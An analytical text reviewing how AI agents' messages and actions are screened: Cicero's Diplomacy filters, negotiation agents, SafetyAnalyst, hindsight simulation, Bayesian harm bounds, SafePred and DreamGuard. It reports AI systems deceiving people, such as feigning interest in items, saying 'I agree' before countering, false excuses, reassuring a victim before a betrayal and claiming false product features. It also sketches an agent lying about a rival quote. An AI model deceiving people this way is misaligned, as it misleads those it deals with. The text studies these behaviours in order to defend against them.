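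The team trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 such conversations between people. It wrote fluent English but accepted offers too readily. An agent that imitates likely replies tends to do this because there are few ways to say yes and many possible counter-offers, which makes each counter-offer unlikely.

To correct this, the team added dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the network writes ten candidate messages. For each candidate, it simulates five ways the conversation could continue to the end, writing both players' lines, and works out how many points the final deal would bring. The score of a candidate *u* is an average over its continuations:

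*R*(*u*) = average of *r*(*o*) × *p*(*o*).

Here *r*(*o*) is the points from deal *o*, and *p*(*o*) is the probability that the network assigns to that deal after the simulated conversation. A confused ending makes *p*(*o*) low, which lowers the score, since players who enter different deals get nothing. If the deals are clear and the five continuations bring 8, 8, 6, 0 and 8 points, the candidate scores 6. The agent sends the candidate with the highest score.

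The team also trained a version with reinforcement learning, in which the network practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model and adjusted itself to win more points. These are the results against people, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| Agent | Agent's score | Human partner's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
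| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The most heavily optimised agent outscored its human partners, but it earned no more than the agent that only imitated people, because so many of its negotiations ended without a deal. In simulations against the imitation agent, it had scored 8.3 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. The imitation agent conceded when the optimised agent repeated a demand, whereas people often preferred to leave with no deal, and this did not show up in the simulations.

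The rollouts also rewarded a habit that nobody had programmed. The agent often began a message with "I agree" and then made a different offer, which frustrated its partners. In the training conversations, "I agree" usually came near the end, and few people resumed bargaining after it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network therefore learned to predict less resistance to any offer that followed those words.

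The agent's other habit was to feign interest in items it didn't value. In one game, hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. It first asked for the hats and the books, then gave up the books as if this were a concession, and got both hats for the full 10 points. People were mostly honest in the training data, so imitation alone would rarely produce this tactic. A score based on results can favour a deceptive message simply because it works in simulation.

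### Checking a message against the plan

Cicero's filters make a narrower prediction. They use a planner to estimate only what the players will do in the current turn.

One of these filters, called intent correspondence, tests whether a message fits the move that Cicero plans to make. It relies on a model that has learned from human games to predict a player's moves from the board and the conversation. The filter computes the probability of Cicero's planned move twice, with and without the candidate message:

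change = *P*(planned move, with the message) − *P*(planned move, without it).

It blocks the message if the change is below −0.005, a drop of more than half a percentage point. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria and the model gives this move a probability of 0.40.

| Candidate message | New probability | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you support me into Bulgaria?" | 0.85 | +0.45 | Passed |
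| "I'm staying out of Bulgaria." | 0.10 | −0.30 | Blocked |
| "How are things going in the west?" | 0.39 | −0.01 | Blocked |

Small talk can lower the probability slightly without contradicting anything, which probably explains many of the false alarms the team found when it calibrated the filter. The 65% recall in that test is uncertain because the set contained only 20 contradictions. The result is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

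In games against people, the filter blocked 18.8% of the generated messages. Brown and colleagues report that a Diplomacy expert reviewed its decisions in five games Cicero played against itself. The expert concluded that most of the blocked messages did not clearly contradict the plan. But they tended to be poor or "generic waffle", so blocking them improved the conversation. The expert found no case in which the filter had blocked a contradictory message that would have helped Cicero.

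Intent correspondence doesn't stop Cicero from revealing too much. The message "I'm taking Munich from you this turn" fits a plan to take Munich, but it also shows the victim what to defend. Brown and colleagues call this information leakage. It resulted from their decision to generate messages from the move Cicero intends to play, which also made the agent more honest and better at coordinating with allies. They added the value-based filter to address the leakage.

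### Predicting the recipient's move

The value-based filter adds a candidate message to the conversation, predicts how the recipient would then play, and calculates how well Cicero's planned move would do against that play. Cicero's planner, piKL, makes the prediction by combining what people usually do in such a situation with what would benefit the recipient.

The first source is the anchor policy, written *τ*. It gives each possible move a probability, based on a model that learned from human games and reads the conversation. The second is *Q*(*a*), the final score that the player can expect after making move *a*, on a scale where the average is about 0.143. The planner assumes that the player wants a high score but pays a penalty for departing from the anchor policy:

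*U*(*π*) = expected score − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*).

Here *π* is the player's actual policy, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and increases as they differ. The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty. For given values of *Q*, the policy that maximises *U* is

*π*(*a*) = *τ*(*a*) e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*) / Σ_*b* *τ*(*b*) e^(*Q*(*b*)/*λ*).

The probability of a move is proportional to its anchor probability times e^(*Q*/*λ*). The sum in the denominator runs over all moves and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

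Here is an illustrative example. A recipient can either retreat, which is worth 0.10 to it, or hold its position, which is worth 0.15. Cicero writes a persuasive message asking it to retreat. The message lifts the anchor probability of retreating from 0.1 to 0.8, because people who receive such a message often comply. With *λ* = 0.02, the two moves get these weights:

- retreat: 0.8 × e^(0.10/0.02) = 0.8 × e^5 ≈ 119
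- hold: 0.2 × e^(0.15/0.02) = 0.2 × e^7.5 ≈ 362

The predicted probability of a retreat is 119 / (119 + 362), or about 0.25. Without the message, the same calculation gives about 0.01. So the planner predicts that the message will have some effect, but much less than the imitation model alone predicts, because retreating is against the recipient's interest.

The result depends heavily on *λ*:

| *λ* | Predicted probability of a retreat | Kind of player |
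|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Almost 0 | Does whatever scores best |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | In between |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | Plays much as people usually do after such a message |

Cicero doesn't know which kind of player it is facing, so it repeatedly draws *λ* from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each a fixed multiple of the one before. In this example, averaging the result over the six values gives about 0.32. Brown and colleagues also raised *λ* in uncertain positions, where they had noticed that people seemed less sensitive to small differences in value.

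The value of a move to the recipient depends on what Cicero does, and vice versa, so the planner repeats this update calculation 256 times for the pair and averages the policies. It evaluates up to 35 moves for each of the two players and uses a faster model to predict the other five players' moves.

### Choosing among eight messages

Once the filter has predicted the recipient's policy *π*ₘ after message *m*, the value of the message is

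*V*(*m*) = Σ_*a* *π*ₘ(*a*) *v*(*a*),

where *v*(*a*) is Cicero's expected final score if it plays its planned move and the recipient plays *a*. The recipient's policy stays fixed during this step, because in the real game the recipient doesn't know which move Cicero has chosen.

Suppose Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria and the recipient has three options. In message A, Cicero boasts that Bulgaria is only the beginning. In message B, it offers help elsewhere in return for support. The numbers are illustrative.

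| Recipient's move | Worth to Cicero | Probability after A | Probability after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Cicero | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Blocks Cicero | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Value of the message** | | **0.125** | **0.168** |

The value of A is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.125. The same sum for B gives 0.168, so B is worth about 4 percentage points more of the final score.

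Cicero scores eight candidates in this way. The filter acts only if the highest and lowest values differ by at least 0.007, or if the highest is at least 1.1 times the lowest. When Cicero is doing badly, the ratio lets the filter act on smaller differences, such as 0.003 when the lowest value is 0.03. When the filter acts, it removes the three lowest-scoring messages, and Cicero picks one of the other five at random.

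Brown and colleagues set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. It removes three of eight messages when it acts, so it blocks about 5.6% of all the candidates it scores, far fewer than the nonsense classifiers do.

Cicero's developers could have made it send the message with the highest value, but they chose to remove only the worst ones to prevent the largest blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. When all eight values are close, the differences may be little more than estimation error, and choosing by them would be overfitting.

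Errors do more damage when a system always picks the message with the highest score. If eight messages are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the eight estimates is on average about 1.4 standard deviations too high. An agent that always sends the top candidate therefore tends to send the message whose value it has overestimated most. The rollouts of Lewis and colleagues had no protection against this, and "I agree" may be a result. Cicero's rule reduces the harm from bad estimates but loses some of the benefit of good ones.

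A weakness of the rule is that it ranks the candidates instead of comparing them with a fixed standard. If six of the eight messages reveal the plan, at least three of those six stay in the pool. If only one reveals it, the filter also discards two harmless messages. The rule also never compares the candidates with sending nothing, which might sometimes be best. For the buying agent, a builder could add "send no e-mail" as a candidate and forecast how the supplier would act if it received none.

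To test the filter, the team showed Diplomacy experts pairs of messages from 127 situations in which it would act. Each pair had one message that had passed the filter and one that it had removed. When the experts had a preference, they chose the message that had passed 62% of the time (p < 0.05), which is better than chance but far from reliable. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%, and the range would be wider if some pairs were ties. The test measured expert opinion, not whether the messages won more points.

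### Letting messages act only through beliefs

A simpler design would train one network to read the conversation and predict Cicero's final score directly. Brown and colleagues avoided this because such a network can learn correlations that are not causal. Allies exchange many friendly messages, for example, so friendly messages would predict success even where they did not cause it.

In Cicero's filter, a message can affect the outcome only by changing the anchor policy, which represents what the players expect each other to do. The planner then works out which moves make sense given those expectations, and the value comes from the resulting board position.

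The team gives an example of what can go wrong without the planning step. Cicero's imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. After Russia wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", the model gave Belgium an 85% probability, even though there had been no such agreement. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as evidence of one. Cicero's planner corrects the error because it also takes into account whether going to Belgium would be good for England.

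In simulated games, a talkative opponent could gain a lot from this confusion. Rules that made Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its average score from 32.0% to 50.4% against six agents that only imitated people. Against six copies of Cicero, the same rules raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, well within the margin of error. A filter that predicted reactions with the imitation model alone would presumably have favoured friendly chatter.

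The assumption leaves out every other way a message can matter. An insult may leave the recipient's best move unchanged this turn and still lose Cicero an ally for the rest of the game. The network that values board positions was trained without any conversations, so it gives a position the same value whether the neighbours trust Cicero or have just caught it breaking a promise. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model longer relationships.

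### When every honest message hurts the sender

Because the value-based filter measures the sender's advantage, it had a side effect that the team's original report doesn't describe. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recounts it in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems.

According to Zijlstra, Cicero stopped writing to a player once it planned to attack that player or do something else the player would dislike. It generated candidate messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero. Cicero sometimes went silent in the same way when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something less favourable.

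The published rule can't produce this silence on its own, because it always leaves five of the eight candidates. The other filters may have rejected the remaining five, or Zijlstra may be describing a version with a different rule. A separate model also decided whether Cicero should write to a player, although its input didn't include Cicero's plans. The account contains no counts, so it's unclear how often Cicero went silent for this reason.

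However, the combination of filters makes the silence easy to understand. The intent-correspondence filter tends to block lies about the planned move, and the value-based filter tends to block the truth if it helps the victim. When Cicero plans an attack, the remaining messages are mostly vague or irrelevant, and the other filters discourage those too.

Cicero often opened the next turn with an excuse like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero did not keep using it on the same player. The victim often accepted that there had been a misunderstanding and continued to cooperate, while Cicero kept its gains.

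The excuse was false, but none of Cicero's filters was designed to catch it. It reads like an ordinary human message, so the nonsense classifiers have little to detect. It is about the past, so it doesn't contradict the next move. And if it calms the recipient, the value-based filter should score it well.

Silence can also reveal a plan. A regular opponent might notice that Cicero stops writing before it attacks and learn to prepare for it. A buying agent that answers every question except those about delivery dates gives the supplier a similar clue. To prevent this, a builder could have the agent decline to discuss delivery dates from the start, even when it has nothing to hide.

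### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Brown and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In December 2022, the team answered questions about this on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, saying that Cicero might change its plans after discussing a move but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Team member Andrew Goff wrote that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, since it meant its messages when it sent them. As a strategic reason for honesty, the team said that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys trust. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* went further and stated that Cicero's creators had intentionally removed its ability to lie.

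*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examines transcripts of Cicero's games and calls it "an expert liar". This is its most serious example: Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England felt safe, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have simply changed its mind, because it reassured England only after arranging the betrayal.

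In another reported example, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

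Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether Cicero intended to deceive anyone. The developers defended the narrower claim that Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them.

Even if that claim is correct, it covers only part of what people mean by honesty. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could make a sincere promise and abandon it less than a minute later. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn. Cicero based messages about later turns on moves that an imitation model rated as likely, so a promise about next year had no real plan behind it. The plan also contained only moves, so it had no bearing on whether Cicero's statements about girlfriends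 or missed messages were true.

The team also trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, as Park and colleagues point out, but this did less for honesty than it may seem because the dialogue model still learned from honest and dishonest messages alike. The team made the subset by removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. It used the subset to train the model that labelled human messages with the moves they referred to.

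The North Sea promise is harder to reconcile with the developers' account. Cicero might have dropped its plan to attack, sincerely reassured England and then returned to the plan. The team also ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine, so two conversations could briefly be based on different plans. Park and colleagues quote the messages but not the plans behind them, so the example doesn't rule out either explanation, though England lost just as much in both cases.

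These examples can't show how often Cicero misled people, because Park and colleagues picked them from many messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 new games. People filled 69 of the places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The human players knew they were facing an AI. They labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked whether each message they received was a lie.

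Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies. Of the 162 human messages they marked as lies, five were lies according to the sender, a precision of about 3%. Senders admitted to 45 lies across all the human messages, so recall was about 11%. The players' suspicion of Cicero is therefore weak evidence that it lied, especially since they knew a machine was playing.

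The researchers also used a program that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the sender's final moves. It detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of messages between people.

The difference nearly disappears when broken commitments are counted per player, because Cicero wrote about twice as many messages as a typical person. The program found 130 broken commitments by the 99 copies of Cicero and 98 by the 69 people, or about 1.3 and 1.4 per player per game. It was inaccurate, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71, and it couldn't detect a broken alliance or a false excuse. By its count, Cicero broke promises about moves roughly as often as people did, which supports neither the description of Cicero as an "expert liar" nor Vice's claim that it could not lie.

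Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation and counted an attempt as successful if a player switched to a suggested move. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people persuading each other. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, mainly through better tactics. The players knew they faced a machine, which may have made them harder to persuade. The value-based filter might therefore have had more influence in the original league, where players did not know.

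People also lied more to Cicero, labelling 5.3% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest the players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. If so, the players had noticed a real limitation, because Cicero's planner did not model relationships beyond the current turn.

### Counting the recipient's interests

Cicero partly accounted for what other players wanted. When it chose a move to suggest to a recipient, it considered only moves that were fairly likely both in its planner's prediction and in human conversations. This excluded most proposals that would plainly hurt the recipient. Meta AI says the plans behind Cicero's messages were often good for both players. But among the acceptable proposals, Cicero chose the one best for itself, and the value-based filter gave no weight to the recipient's score.

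Scoring messages by the agent's own gain doesn't always hurt the other side. The deals that Lewis and colleagues' most optimised agent reached with people were efficient 82.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the agent that only imitated people. A deal is efficient if no other division would help one player without hurting the other. The optimised agent pushed harder for the items it valued, so fewer items went to the player who valued them less. However, its partners averaged 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 against the imitation agent, mostly because more negotiations failed.

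Outside a game, an agent's advantage may come at the expense of someone who never agreed to play. Brown and colleagues warn that the same way of controlling messages could help someone teach a partner a new skill or defraud the partner of money. The obvious remedy is to add the recipient's gain to the score, with a weight *w*:

score = gain to the client + *w* × gain to the recipient.

With *w* = 0, this is Cicero's approach. With *w* = 1, the recipient counts as much as the client.

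For the buying agent, a positive weight can make the filter approve messages that harm the client. Suppose that revealing the deadline leads the supplier to add $20,000 to the price, which leaves the client $7,500 worse off after allowing for the lower risk of delay. If the supplier gains the full $20,000 and *w* is 0.5, the score is −$7,500 + $10,000 = $2,500, so the filter approves the message. With *w* = 1, the agent has no reason to bargain over the price, because any saving for the client is an equal loss for the supplier.

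A weight below 1 doesn't prevent dishonesty either. Suppose the agent falsely tells a supplier that it has a cheaper quote from a competitor, and the supplier cuts its price by $6,000. The score is $6,000 × (1 − *w*), which is positive for any *w* below 1. A builder could instead forbid messages that leave the supplier worse off than silence would. This would block the false quote but also a real one, because both cost the supplier $6,000 and a score based on the immediate result can't distinguish them.

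A longer forecast could distinguish them. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier discovers the lie and ends a relationship worth $80,000 to the client, the expected loss is $8,000 and the lie is no longer profitable. But this gives the agent a reason to be honest only where discovery is likely and the relationship is valuable, and better forecasts might also help it choose when lying is safest.

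Binding agreements remove one kind of deception. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes Diplomacy agents that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts, so neither side can profit by agreeing to a move and then making a different one. A purchase order similarly binds both sides to a price and a delivery date, but it doesn't cover the claims that led the supplier to sign.

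A builder who wants an honest agent therefore needs to test separately whether its statements are true, and predicted profit must not override the result. Before predicting the supplier's response, the buying agent's filter could compare any claim about a rival quote with the quotes on file and block the message if none matches.

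## Forecasting harm before an agent acts or speaks

Cicero's value-based filter could measure a message by its effect on the game's final score. Most settings outside games have no such score, so the filter has to forecast who might be hurt, how badly and how likely the harm is. Its builder has to decide how to weigh those harms against each other and against the benefits.

Most research on forecasting harm concerns actions, such as deleting a file or changing a setting, because a program can often check what an action did. Only two of the systems below deal with conversation. SafetyAnalyst judges users' requests, and hindsight simulation trains chatbots.

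### Adding up harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, describe a system that judges a request by imagining that a language model answers it in full. SafetyAnalyst lists everyone the answer might affect, the harmful and beneficial actions it might lead to, and the effects of each action on each person or group. It gives every effect three labels:

- likelihood: low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%)
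- extent: minor, significant, substantial or major
- immediacy: immediate or later

If a user asks for a post accusing a competitor of faking its safety tests, the list might include lost income for the competitor (high, significant, immediate) and a warning to its customers (low, substantial, later).

A separate formula then adds up the effects:

*H* = Σ *γ* × *W*(action) × *W*(likelihood) × *W*(extent) × *W*(immediacy).

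The sum runs over every effect of every action on every stakeholder, and a higher *H* means a more harmful request. The weights for harms lie between 0 and 1. Beneficial actions have a weight of −1, so they lower the score. The factor *γ* discounts benefits and later effects. There are 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for kinds of harmful action, such as defamation or breach of privacy. The team fitted the weights to 500 requests, half of them labelled harmful.

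In the fitted version, a benefit counts for 7.59% as much as a harm. A harm with the top weight on every dimension adds 1 to the score, and a benefit that is just as likely, large and immediate subtracts 0.0759, so it takes 14 such benefits to outweigh the harm.

Some of the other fitted weights would be dangerous in a real filter. Unlikely effects get almost no weight, and significant, substantial and major harms all get the same weight. A one-in-four chance of many deaths would therefore barely raise the score, and a likely loss that someone could repair with effort would raise it as much as a likely catastrophe. The requests used for fitting were labelled only as harmful or not, so the labels contained no direct information about how much worse one harm is than another. The main advantage of the design is that a builder can correct these weights by hand without retraining the language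 model.

The score also depends on how finely the model divides stakeholders into groups. If it lists "customers" as three groups, harm to them counts three times. For harmful requests, it listed an average of 15 stakeholders, with about four harmful actions for each and three to four effects for each action, or roughly 210 harmful effects. The same calculation for harmless requests gives about 90. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from the length of the list.

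On six sets of test requests, SafetyAnalyst reached an average F1 of 0.81. WildGuard, the best of the dedicated moderation models that the team tested on all six, averaged just under 0.72. GPT-4, with a simple prompt and no list of effects, did as well as SafetyAnalyst, at 0.82. SafetyAnalyst beat WildGuard on only the two largest sets. About 90% of the test requests came from sets with no harmless requests, on which a filter that flagged everything would score a perfect 1.

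SafetyAnalyst's forecasts were less convincing than its verdicts. Li and colleagues paid people to review the harmful effects it predicted, and the reviewers found 54% of them plausible. The team also shuffled the labels on the effects to see which ones affected the verdicts. Shuffling the likelihoods cut F1 on ordinary requests from 0.91 to 0.82, but shuffling extent or immediacy made almost no difference. The system can therefore reach the right verdict even when about half of the effects it lists are implausible, so the list isn't a reliable account of what would happen.

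Writing the list also takes time. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per request, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware. Running the harm and benefit models in parallel would halve SafetyAnalyst's time.

An output filter could apply the same method to a message the agent has written instead of an imagined answer. The published tests cover only requests, so they don't show how well this would work.

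### Keeping the message out of its own forecast

A forecast can also go wrong because the forecaster believes the message. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem in chatbot training. Developers commonly have people rate a chatbot's answers, then adjust the model towards the highly rated ones. Someone who rates a shopping assistant straight after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can make that guess more favourable by lying. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant trained in the usual way falsely claimed that two of the three models had it.

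The remedy is hindsight simulation. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, if anything. A world model then simulates the result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. A language model judges which conversation is better only after this simulation, and the assistant learns from that choice.

The team tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people:

| | Usual training | Hindsight simulation |
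|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, with lower positive values for more expensive suitable products. The two assistants' immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a filter that predicted only how pleased the recipient would be could not have distinguished between the assistants.

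Hindsight simulation is a training method and doesn't check messages as an agent sends them, but Liang and colleagues' explanation of why it works also applies to filters. The world model doesn't get its facts from the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the facts. This holds even if the world model makes mistakes, as long as the message cannot influence those mistakes.

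Suppose the buying agent is about to tell its client, "The supplier has guaranteed delivery on 12 March", when the supplier only said it hoped to deliver by then. A forecaster that treats the message as true predicts a satisfied client. A better one would take the facts from the supplier's e-mails and use the message only to predict what the client will do next. It might then predict that the client will cancel a backup order and that the production line will stop.

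The outcomes in this study were unusually easy to forecast, since the world model mostly had to look up whether a product had a feature. Predicting whether a supplier will deliver on time is much harder.

### When plausible forecasts disagree

A single probability of harm can hide serious uncertainty. For example, a filter might use three hypotheses about a supplier, some of which past dealings make more credible than others.

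| Theory | Credibility | Chance that the message does harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier ignores signs of urgency | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| The supplier charges urgent buyers more | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| The supplier tells the client's competitors | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to an average chance of harm of about 0.16, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would let the message through. But if the supplier charges urgent buyers more, the chance of harm is 0.40, twice the threshold.

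In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the most cautious theory that is still plausible. Their simplest rule selects the theory with the largest product of credibility and predicted chance of harm, then treats that predicted chance, here 0.40, as an upper bound. They prove that, given enough independent observations, the true probability of harm will not exceed this bound. As evidence accumulates, the true theory becomes the most credible, so another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

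The team has another rule for messages that aren't independent, as in a negotiation, where each message depends on those before it. The filter ranks the theories by credibility and keeps each theory that holds at least a share *α* of the combined credibility of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With *α* = 0.1, the filter drops the theory about competitors, because its credibility of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total, and the bound stays at 0.40. With *α* = 0.04, the filter keeps that theory and the bound rises to 0.90.

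The bound holds throughout with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* if

*α* < *δ* × *P*(true theory),

where *P* is the credibility that the filter gave the true theory before it had any evidence. If the true theory isn't on the list at all, there is no guarantee.

This condition is very demanding. Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simple simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. The filter started with 1,024 equally credible settings of the unknown rewards. If each setting counts as a separate theory, a 95% guarantee requires an *α* below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. But when *α* was close to zero, the filter rejected almost every action. With middling values, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a filter that used the average.

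The mathematics covers messages as well as actions, but nobody can yet write down every plausible theory of how a supplier behaves or calculate exactly how credible each one is. The team lists this as an open problem, along with limiting excessive caution and allowing for errors in the estimates. A builder can still use the idea, without the guarantee, by getting a forecast under each of several assumptions about the recipient and acting on the worst credible forecast.

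### World models that look ahead

Some actions cause damage long after they appear to have worked. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project runs, but the upgrade breaks other software that needed the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A filter that judges only whether the upgrade looks safe now would probably allow it.

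SafePred uses a language model as its world model. Before the agent acts, the model receives the task, a description of the screen, the agent's recent steps and a set of written policies. It predicts in words how the action will change the screen and affect the task later, including whether the action can be undone. It then lists the policies the action would break, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and must propose another action and revise its plan.

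Chen and colleagues have the model forecast later consequences in a single summary instead of simulating one screen after another, because errors in the predicted screens would accumulate.

Researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. They used WASP, which tests whether web agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, and 100 tasks from OS-Harm, which tests agents on an ordinary computer. The OS-Harm tasks involve either planted instructions or the agent's own misbehaviour. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system, judges each action without forecasting.

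| Safeguard | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, partly because its explanations helped the agent return to the task. It also used nearly twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent and took three times as long.

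These results are weaker evidence about delayed harm than they seem. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks, where SafePred gained most, as short-term risks. They found 44 tasks with long-term risks in OS-Harm. The unprotected agent already followed the policy in 41 of them, and SafePred raised this to 44. The team reports that the agent with SafePred completed 35% of these tasks, but the totals for all 100 tasks and for the short-term ones imply that it completed 11 of 44, or 25%, one more task than without any safeguard.

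A filter can make forecasts much faster if it doesn't write them out in words. DreamGuard (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network combines these with a running summary of the agent's earlier steps and predicts the next state, also as numbers. Each step takes about the same amount of computation however long the run becomes.

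From the predicted state, DreamGuard calculates one score for immediate harm and another for a run that is heading towards harm. To train the latter, the team gave the steps before a harmful action labels that shrink with distance:

label = e^(−(*d* − 1)/1.5),

where *d* is the number of steps until the harmful action. The labels are 1 for one step before, about 0.51 for two and 0.26 for three. Earlier steps get 0. In an agent that finds an internal file, copies it to a shared folder and then publishes a link, the first two steps may look routine. The training teaches the network to treat them as warnings when they occur in this order.

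DreamGuard averages the early-warning score in two ways, over the whole run and over the latest few steps, and combines both averages with the immediate score:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*p*₁)(1 − *w*₂*p*₂)(1 − *w*₃*p*₃).

With weights of 1, scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give a combined score *S* of 0.79, so several moderate warnings can produce a strong one. The system blocks the action if the immediate score is too high and puts it on hold if *S* is too high.

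A long run gives a filter many chances to raise a false alarm. To allow for this, Lin and colleagues recorded the highest score in each safe run and chose a threshold that only a fixed share of those runs exceeded. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score.

DreamGuard was trained on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. On new runs from the same collection, it stopped 96.3% of the unsafe runs before the harmful action, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of the safe ones. Judging from these percentages, the test probably had only about 27 runs of each kind. With the same thresholds, it raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs from another collection, AgentDojo. On ASSE-Security, where the danger tends to be in a single action, it intervened early in 34.8% of the unsafe runs. A builder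 would have to recalibrate the thresholds on the agent's own tasks.

Lin and colleagues also ran several safeguards alongside a working agent based on GPT-5.1, on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless tasks:

| Safeguard | Unsafe tasks handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| TS-Guard | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

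TS-Guard checks actions without forecasting how risk will develop, and it came within three tasks of DreamGuard. SafePred did far worse than in its own developers' tests, but the tasks and the agent were different and a competing team had adapted it, so this result isn't enough to judge how good it is. The difference in speed is clearer, with DreamGuard taking about 25 milliseconds per check and SafePred between 7 and 19 seconds.

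### How much the forecasts contribute

A safeguard that forecasts harm may work for reasons unrelated to the forecast. For example, an agent that has to stop and reconsider may become more careful regardless of the forecast. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects. They ran agents based on four models under three conditions: no forecasts, forecasts the agent could request and ignore, and binding forecasts that could block an action until the agent revised it. The forecasting method followed SafePred, and in the main tests each model produced the forecasts for its own agent.

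One set of tasks was digital, such as filing reports or making reservations under rules about access and privacy. Each cell gives the score for following those rules, then the score for completing the task, both out of 100.

| Agent's model | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Binding forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
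| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
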